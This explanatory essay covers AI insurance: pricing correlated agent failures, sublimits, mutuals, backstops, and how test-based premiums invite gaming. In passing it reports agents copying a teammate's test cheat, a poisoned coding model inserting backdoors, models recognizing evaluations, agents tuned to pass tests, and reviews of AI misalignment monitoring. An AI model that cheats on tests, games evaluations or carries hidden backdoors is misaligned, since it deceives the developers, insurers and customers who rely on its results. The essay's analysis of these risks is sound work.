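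The effect varies a lot between models and tasks. All the networks used a single OpenAI model. In smaller tests, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. If all 256 agents belong to one company, the result may be one large claim on one policy. The same behavior would cause claims on many policies at once only if agents at different companies read each other's work, as they might in a shared code library.

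### A limit in place of a probability

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. With risk, "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances is known", as quoted in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world*. With uncertainty, the situation is too unusual for anyone to assign probabilities with confidence.

The reinsurer Gen Re applied this distinction to AI and cyber insurance in August 2026. It compares risk to drawing from an urn with one amber marble and 19 blue ones, where it is easy to calculate a fair price for a bet on amber. A second urn also holds 20 marbles, but nobody knows how many are amber. Gen Re compares the largest AI failures to the second urn because none has yet happened at scale. A model will still produce a probability for these failures, but only by relying on an assumption that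 nobody has checked.

Gen Re gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $15,000 premium and a $2 million limit. Premiums total $150 million. About 2% of customers have an ordinary incident each year, costing $250,000 on average, so the insurer can estimate from its own past claims that ordinary incidents will cost it about $50 million a year.

Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers write software with the same AI coding assistant, and someone has corrupted the assistant's underlying model so that its code contains a hidden way in for attackers. The insurer has no record of such an event. It can only calculate the most it could have to pay:

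4,000 × $2 million = $8 billion

That is 53 years of premiums. Gen Re's answer is to write a sublimit into each policy, a lower limit that applies only to losses from a shared software source. With a sublimit of $100,000:

4,000 × $100,000 = $400 million

This is 267% of a year's premiums, and ordinary claims bring the total to 300%. Gen Re chose the sublimit with reinsurance in mind. Many cyber reinsurers take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and claims but stop paying when claims reach about 300% of their premium. A reinsurer with a half share on those terms pays at most $225 million. The insurer pays the other $225 million if there is a sublimit, but could have to pay more than $7.8 billion without one.

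The $400 million figure depends on the insurer knowing which customers use the assistant. If it doesn't know, the sublimit still caps the loss from one event at $1 billion, or $100,000 for each of the 10,000 policies.

This ceiling holds whatever the probability is, as Gen Re says, but the insurer still needs the probability to set a price. If the event has a 1% chance per year of costing the full $400 million, the insurer should charge $4 million a year for it in total. If the chance is 10%, it should charge $40 million, more than a quarter of its premiums. The sublimit only lets the insurer survive getting the probability wrong. It also leaves most of the loss with customers, who would bear $7.6 billion if all 4,000 firms lost $2 million each.

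### What a rough estimate can still settle

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the problem is even worse than the one Knight described, because nobody has yet imagined some of the events that could happen. They still propose to estimate the risk by having one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would repeat this regularly so that they miss fewer events over time.

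Insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024, the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Although no such attack had happened, insurers could look up which nearby buildings and workers they covered. The cost of a given event is usually easier to estimate than its probability.

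Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under their assumptions, the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. That's an easy standard to beat, since an estimate based only on past events is zero for anything that hasn't happened yet. But they haven't shown that underwriters can estimate the probabilities well.

For some decisions, though, a rough probability is enough. Suppose the underwriters put the chance of the coding-assistant event between 1% and 10% a year. That range is far too wide to set a price. But an insurer that has to survive all but the worst year in 200 must be able to pay the $400 million anywhere in the range, because even 1% is more than 1 in 200. A range from 0.1% to 10% wouldn't settle whether the insurer needs that much capital, but a cautious insurer could still hold the money or lower the sublimit.

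### Building a catastrophe model for AI

Like a hurricane model, an AI catastrophe model would need event rates, a record of who is exposed and an estimate of the damage. CSIS finds that no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk from many companies sharing a few models. Trout and colleagues urge modeling firms to write formal scenarios with estimates of the largest probable loss and of the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge have done this for cyberattacks.

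The exposure record is probably the easiest part to build. Insurers could ask customers which models, cloud companies and software tools they use, although Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically today. They would also like to map which agents communicate with each other. The field that studies how groups of agents fail is still tiny, and Trout and colleagues doubt that more than 50 people worldwide work in it full-time.

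Simulation could help most with estimating the damage. To study the corrupted coding assistant, a tester could put the same fault into copies of 50 customers' systems, chosen at random from the 4,000, and count how many let the dangerous code through. If 15 did, the estimated share would be 30%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 44%. If every affected customer claimed the full $100,000 sublimit, the insurer would lose about $120 million, and probably between $76 million and $176 million.

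This would be much more informative than assuming that all 4,000 customers fail. It would also show whether they fail together, which separate tests with different faults can't show. But as with other injected faults, the exercise doesn't show how often the fault occurs, so q has to come from elsewhere.

### Mutual insurers

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it provides no outside money for claims unless it buys reinsurance.

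Trout and colleagues instead suggest a mutual insurer that the leading AI developers would own together and that would cover them against catastrophes. American nuclear operators have one called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Because each member helps pay for the others' accidents, it has a reason to demand good safety practices from them and to share the cost of research. Members also know more about the technology than an outside insurer does.

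A mutual with few members has trouble raising enough money in advance. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 billion loss. A fair contribution is $100 million each per year, or $500 million in total, so they need 20 years to collect enough for one loss. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is 63%. The mutual would need reinsurance or the right to bill its members after an accident, which the American nuclear scheme has. If the developers' models share a weakness, several members could need the money at the same time.

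### Government backstops

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers couldn't cover a catastrophe costing more than the low tens of billions of dollars. Governments have stepped in before when insurers wouldn't cover such losses. Britain helped create Pool Re, a terrorism reinsurer, in 1993 after bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market, and the United States set up its terrorism insurance program in 2002. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI, which would cover losses from certified catastrophes above an amount that the industry pays itself.

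Deciding what counts as a catastrophe would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, all under one regulator. A fault in an AI model could cause small losses at thousands of companies over several months, and someone would have to decide whether these were a single event. CSIS concludes that the nuclear scheme wouldn't work for AI without a new trigger and new rules for sharing the cost between developers and their customers.

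A backstop would let insurers price ordinary AI failures from tests and claims without having to survive the worst case. It could also make them less careful. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism insurance program as a subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard, while the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income. They suggest that a government could demand better security from AI companies in return for its support, and could give insurers summary results from classified tests of the companies' models.

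The government would still need a probability to charge a fair price. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance each year of having to pay $50 billion, and so charges $500 million a year. If the true chance is 5%, taxpayers are subsidizing AI insurance by $2 billion a year on average.

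## How would premiums based on tests change the way developers test?

Premiums based on test results give developers a reason to improve those results. They can do this by making their systems safer or by making the tests easier to pass, and the second option often costs less.

### When a fix pays for itself

Suppose the retailer's agent misreads refund dates, and this fault causes a quarter of the expected claims. Fixing it lowers the expected loss from $40,000 to $30,000. If the insurer's other charges stay the same, the $70,000 premium falls:

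new premium = ($30,000 + $6,000 + $10,000) ÷ 0.8 = $57,500

Fixing the fault saves the retailer $12,500 a year in premiums, so it should do so if the fix costs less. Under a flat premium, it would save nothing and have less reason to fix the fault, which is the moral hazard that test-based pricing is meant to counter.

In practice the saving may be much smaller, because an insurer that gives the test result only a quarter of the weight in its estimate would cut the premium by about $3,100. The saving also reflects only insured losses. Of the travel agency's 500 wrong answers a year, 200 cost customers something but only five lead to a payment, so the premium gives the agency no reason to prevent the other 195.

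The fault may also lie in the model that the retailer rents. A thousand retailers with the same fault would together save $12.5 million a year if the model's developer fixed it. But the developer doesn't pay their premiums, and no single retailer has much influence over the developer.

### Monitored drivers

The best evidence that measurement changes behavior comes from car insurance. Some insurers offer drivers a device that records behavior such as hard braking, and later charge less to those who do well. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a voluntary program of this kind at a major American insurer. The data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who did became another 30% safer while the insurer monitored them.

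An insurer has to distinguish drivers who were already safer from drivers who are safer only while monitored. Suppose average drivers make ten claims per hundred drivers a year, and those who volunteer for monitoring would make eight without it but make 5.6 with it. The monitored group makes 44% fewer claims than average, but only 2.4 of the 4.4 fewer claims come from a change in behavior. If the drivers return to their old habits when monitoring ends, an insurer that based its prices on the monitored period will get 43% more claims than it charged for.

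A developer could similarly put its best engineers on an agent in the weeks before a test and move them elsewhere afterward. But a driver can do little to improve accelerometer readings except drive gently, which is what the insurer wants, while a developer can improve an agent's test score without changing how the agent treats customers.

### The untested side of the car

Carmakers have done something like this with crash tests. In 2012 the insurer-funded institute IIHS began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side of a car hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of these then earned the top rating.

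IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs with top ratings into the barrier on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned the top rating on that side. In a Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side. In response, IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and soon required a decent result for its highest award.

The original test still did some good. IIHS later found that drivers of cars with the top driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest. Carmakers had made real improvements on the driver's side, which the institute tested, but some had not extended them to the passenger side. The ratings work mainly through car buyers rather than premiums, so this is evidence about tests that affect sales, and only indirectly about insurance prices. The passenger-side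 ratings also came five years after the first test, and most AI systems that developers had tuned to an insurer's test would be out of use well before that much time had passed.

Tuning an AI system to an insurer's test can be worse than strengthening only the side of a car that is crash-tested, because it may protect nobody. Suppose the retailer can fix its date fault properly for $9,000, or spend $2,000 training its agent on the kind of refund question the insurer uses. Either would lower the premium by $12,500, to $57,500, so the retailer would gain $3,500 from the fix or $10,500 from the training. With the training, expected claims would stay at $40,000, and the insurer's expected loss ratio would rise from 57% to 70%.

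When a model scores well on a safety test, outsiders often can't tell whether the model is safer or training has simply taught it to game the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes this point about the alignment benchmarks that AI companies report.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strongly rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest, so a weak reward may be best. This is a reason for an insurer to offer only small discounts for good test results until it knows how well its tests predict claims.

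### Reporting the best of several tests

A developer can also report a lower failure rate by repeating a test and choosing the best result. Suppose an agent fails 4% of a tester's difficult scenarios, and each test uses a random 500 of them. The typical sampling error is about 0.9 percentage points. If the developer runs five such tests and reports the best, the reported rate will average about 3%, a quarter lower than the true rate, even though the agent hasn't changed.

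Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Among 27 equally good versions, the highest score would typically be about two standard errors too high by luck alone.

The leaderboard's operators replied that they publish a score only for the version a company releases. That is a reasonable answer to the luck problem, since votes cast after the release will gradually correct a lucky start, but it doesn't help if the version on the leaderboard isn't the one people get. Meta's second-ranked entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the operators added it.

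An insurer can deal with both problems by registering every test before it starts, averaging the results, and checking that the tested version is the one it insures. But it would have to know about the private tests, which developers have no obvious reason to disclose.

### When silence gives a bad result away

In theory, an insurer might not need to force developers to disclose their test results. Suppose four developers have tested their systems and know their expected annual losses are $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. The insurer charges each developer that discloses its results its own expected loss, and charges each of the others the average expected loss of those that don't disclose. If nobody discloses, that average is $50,000, so the two safest developers show their results. The average for the other two is then $70,000, so the one with an expected loss of $60,000 shows its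 results too. The insurer can now infer that the last developer's expected loss is $80,000 without seeing its results.

Economists call this unraveling. It depends on the insurer being able to verify the results, and on its knowing that everybody has some.

Now suppose testing costs half of all developers $3,000 and the other half $15,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. Only the first half test. Of every eight developers, four haven't tested and have an average loss of $50,000, while two have tested and are hiding bad results:

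price for silence = (4 × $50,000 + $60,000 + $80,000) ÷ 6 = $56,700

Developers whose test results would bring premiums of $60,000 or $80,000 are better off staying silent, so unraveling stops halfway. A developer who tests would pay $20,000 or $40,000 after one of the two better results, and the $56,700 price for silence after either of the two worse ones. The average across the four results is $43,300, which is $13,300 less than the price for silence, so the test is worth buying at $3,000 but not at $15,000.

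A rule that developers must disclose any test results they have would leave the insurer knowing less than it did without the rule. The insurer could infer that a developer that disclosed nothing hadn't tested, and would charge it $50,000. A developer that tested would pay $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000, depending on the result, which also averages $50,000. Testing would no longer save money on average, so no developer would spend $3,000 on it.

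Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analyzed this tradeoff in 2012 for firms that learn about dangers in their products. For any given amount of testing, buyers are better off if firms have to disclose the results. But firms test more if they can keep quiet about bad results, so either rule can be better overall. The difference disappears in their model if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless.

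The example leaves out one of the main reasons to test, which is to find and fix faults. Suppose a developer with an expected loss of $80,000 could halve it for $10,000 once a test had found the cause, a net saving of $30,000. A developer has a one-in-four chance of being in this position, so the potential saving alone makes a test worth $7,500, more than its $3,000 cost. A disclosure rule should therefore discourage testing least for faults that are cheap to repair.

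An insurer can also require the test, which the example doesn't allow for, so that a customer can't choose to remain ignorant. AIUC does this every quarter. This works for the tests that the insurer thinks of, but a developer could still choose not to investigate a weakness it suspects, especially if a court might later treat the results as proof that it knew about the danger.

Car insurance shows a version of the same problem on the insurer's side. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied had to offer large discounts because many drivers were reluctant to be monitored. Safer drivers did not leave the unmonitored group in such numbers that it collapsed. Jin and Vasserman used an economic model to predict that if the insurer had to make its monitoring data public, it would have less reason to pay for the data, so it would monitor fewer drivers, and customers would end up worse off.

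### False answers on cyber applications

Some customers give an insurer wrong information. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, over its application for cyber insurance. The company had said that it required a second proof of identity for access to its systems, but after a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed within weeks to cancel the policy as if it had never existed, so no court decided whether the company had lied or misunderstood the question.

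Even a penalty as harsh as canceling the policy deters false statements only if the insurer is likely to discover them. Suppose the retailer invents a test report to save $12,500 a year. If there is a one-in-four chance that the insurer finds out and refuses to pay, the retailer loses $10,000 a year in expected claims payments, so lying is profitable. If the chance is one in two, it loses $20,000, which is more than it saves. Insurers tend to investigate after a large claim, so a false report may never be discovered if the retailer makes only small claims.

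Canceling the policy of a developer with little money may also leave the people it harmed with nobody to pay them. And the penalty can fall on a customer who misled the insurer by mistake, as in the cyber example of forgotten accounts.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers already publish estimates of their own risks, and outsiders have begun to check them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that the company's models could cause a catastrophe. The company raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

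METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the misalignment section a more independent review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

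An insurer that looked only at the rating would have seen two parties agree on a rating of "low". The reasons for the rating matter more, because they determine how long it will stay valid. If the models are safe mostly because they aren't yet capable enough to do great harm, a more capable version needs a new price, however well the old one behaved.

The review also shows how much an outside checker can depend on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and their conclusions didn't change during the publication review.

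METR has had some influence on what Anthropic publishes. METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), led to revisions of both the company's report and the review. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

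Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR found more to question with the greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

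More access also led to more confidential evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing. An insurer might reasonably ask to see the full version before covering a company for billions of dollars.

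None of this produced a failure probability that an insurer could use. For a possible $1 billion loss, a 0.01% chance per year adds $100,000 to the expected loss and a 1% chance adds $10 million, and people could describe either chance as low. Anthropic raised its own rating from "very low" to "low" when no premium depended on it. If the change had cost the company several million dollars a year, it would have had a strong reason to argue against it.

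### Hidden tests and independent testers

Insurers can make tests harder to game by keeping the questions secret. But whoever runs the insured agent can usually read its logs, so a question stays secret only until its first use. The insurer therefore needs new questions for each test, drawn from the same operating profile so that scores remain comparable.

New scenarios can also reveal that a developer has tuned an agent to the published ones. Suppose an agent fails 1% of 1,000 published scenarios and 4% of 1,000 new ones of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so a difference of 3 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer should base its price on the 4%, and might want to ask the developer for an explanation.

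A secret test is of little use if the tester wants the customer to pass. The most convincing evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits, published in 2013, in which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

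The experiment shows that the same kind of auditor can report very different results under different rules. It changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the payment mattered compared with the rechecks.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose similar rules for the most advanced AI companies. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Their proposal has four levels of assurance. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they say that the top two levels aren't feasible yet. (Some of them work for METR or AIUC, which would both have more to do if companies followed this advice.)

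Having the insurer pay the tester removes the customer's influence over the tester, and the insurer loses money if the tests are too lenient. The insurer can still prefer a lenient test in the short run, because a strict one drives customers to competitors, and the claims that would show the strict test was justified may take years to arrive.

### Logs and later adjustments

Records of real use are harder to game than tests because they come from the activity the insurer covers. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers uncovered this by measuring exhaust on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

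Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with AI model suppliers to track how much customers use the models and to monitor those customers' safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring alongside periodic audits, since an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Continuous monitoring also fits the evidence from drivers, who drove more safely while someone was watching.

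Logs raise privacy concerns because they contain customers' conversations, and somebody has to recognize the failures in them. The retailer could also lower its apparent failure rate by changing what it logs, for example by no longer recording disputes that staff settled by phone.

An insurer can also adjust the price based on later claims. The experience-adjusted premium described earlier cost the retailer $45,000 at the start plus $12,500 for each claim, up to four. A real fix that cuts expected claims from 2 to 1.5 lowers the average claim charges by about $5,600. To give the full reward of $12,500, the insurer only has to take another $6,900 off the starting price when the test result improves. A retailer that just tunes its agent to the test gets the $6,900, but its average claim charges don't fall, so it gains much less from tuning than before.

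This is probably the best remedy for agents that cause a few claims a year, because it doesn't require anyone to detect the gaming. It has almost no effect on failures that happen once in a century. It can also tempt a customer to settle small claims privately, which hides information the insurer needs.

An insurer could reasonably combine these remedies for the ordinary mistakes of a customer-service agent. For example, it could use new questions each quarter, pay an outside tester itself, and base part of the premium on claims. But testing this often could cost more than a quarter of the retailer's premium, so the insurer may have to test a random sample of small customers and rely on penalties for the rest.

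### Insurers as private regulators

Some researchers hope that insurers will not only reward good test results but also make the whole industry safer. Trout defines the goal as a net regulatory effect, meaning that insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance causes. Researchers agree that this sometimes happens, but disagree about how often and under what conditions.

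Trout's case is strongest for firms that couldn't pay for the harm they might do. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance per year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend $2 million a year to remove the danger. If it had to insure the full $1 billion at a price based on risk, removing the danger would save it about $10 million a year in premiums.

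The developer wouldn't buy that policy voluntarily, since it would pay $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Trout therefore wants governments to require cover, but only for catastrophic risks that policies usually exclude. A single insurer would provide it, ideally the kind of mutual described earlier, and developers couldn't use their own captives instead. Trout expects less benefit from covering product failures that harm the customer, because a company that sells bad products already loses business.

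This proposal is somewhat at odds with pricing from tests, because insurance would improve safety most for rare catastrophes, and tests measure the probability of those failures worst. Tests can give a usable rate for failures such as wrong answers about refunds, but developers already have a reason to reduce those because they make customers unhappy. A catastrophe insurer would have to rely more on inspections and conditions of cover than on a measured failure rate, as nuclear insurers do.

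Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the main case against regulation by insurance in 2022, and Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff later extended those doubts to AI, using the record of cyber insurance described earlier. Trout summarizes the critics' examples: insurers have failed to limit moral hazard or work together, and have underpriced policies to win customers. Some have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

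Competition makes several of these failures likely. An insurer that spends $1 million to find out which safeguards prevent AI failures can't easily stop competitors from using its findings. If ten insurers share the market equally, it pays the whole cost and gets about a tenth of the benefit. A monopoly mutual, owned by the developers it insures, would avoid this problem, but those developers would be setting their own safety rules and might be slow to punish one another.

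Trout and colleagues point to cases where insurers did cooperate. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. The Closed Claims Project pooled records of medical malpractice claims and turned them into safety advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. Trout and colleagues now propose a research institute for AI agents modeled on IIHS. The two past efforts are encouraging, but they worked mainly through shared data and standards, so they don't show that charging each customer according to a test score makes customers safer.

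There seems to be no direct evidence on that question for AI. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, the simulation of an AI insurance market mentioned earlier, found that 84% of firms ended up using AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 75% when they couldn't. But it held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so it left out the incentives that Trout and the critics disagree about.

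An insurer could run an experiment to find out whether discounts for good test results reduce claims. It could take 200 customers like the retailer, offer a random half of them large discounts for good results, and charge the others a flat price. If the discounts reduce claims by 25%, the discount group should have about 150 claims in a year and the flat-price group about 200. The insurer would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a difference that large. If test scores improved in the discount group but claims didn't fall, the insurer would conclude that it had been paying only for better scores.
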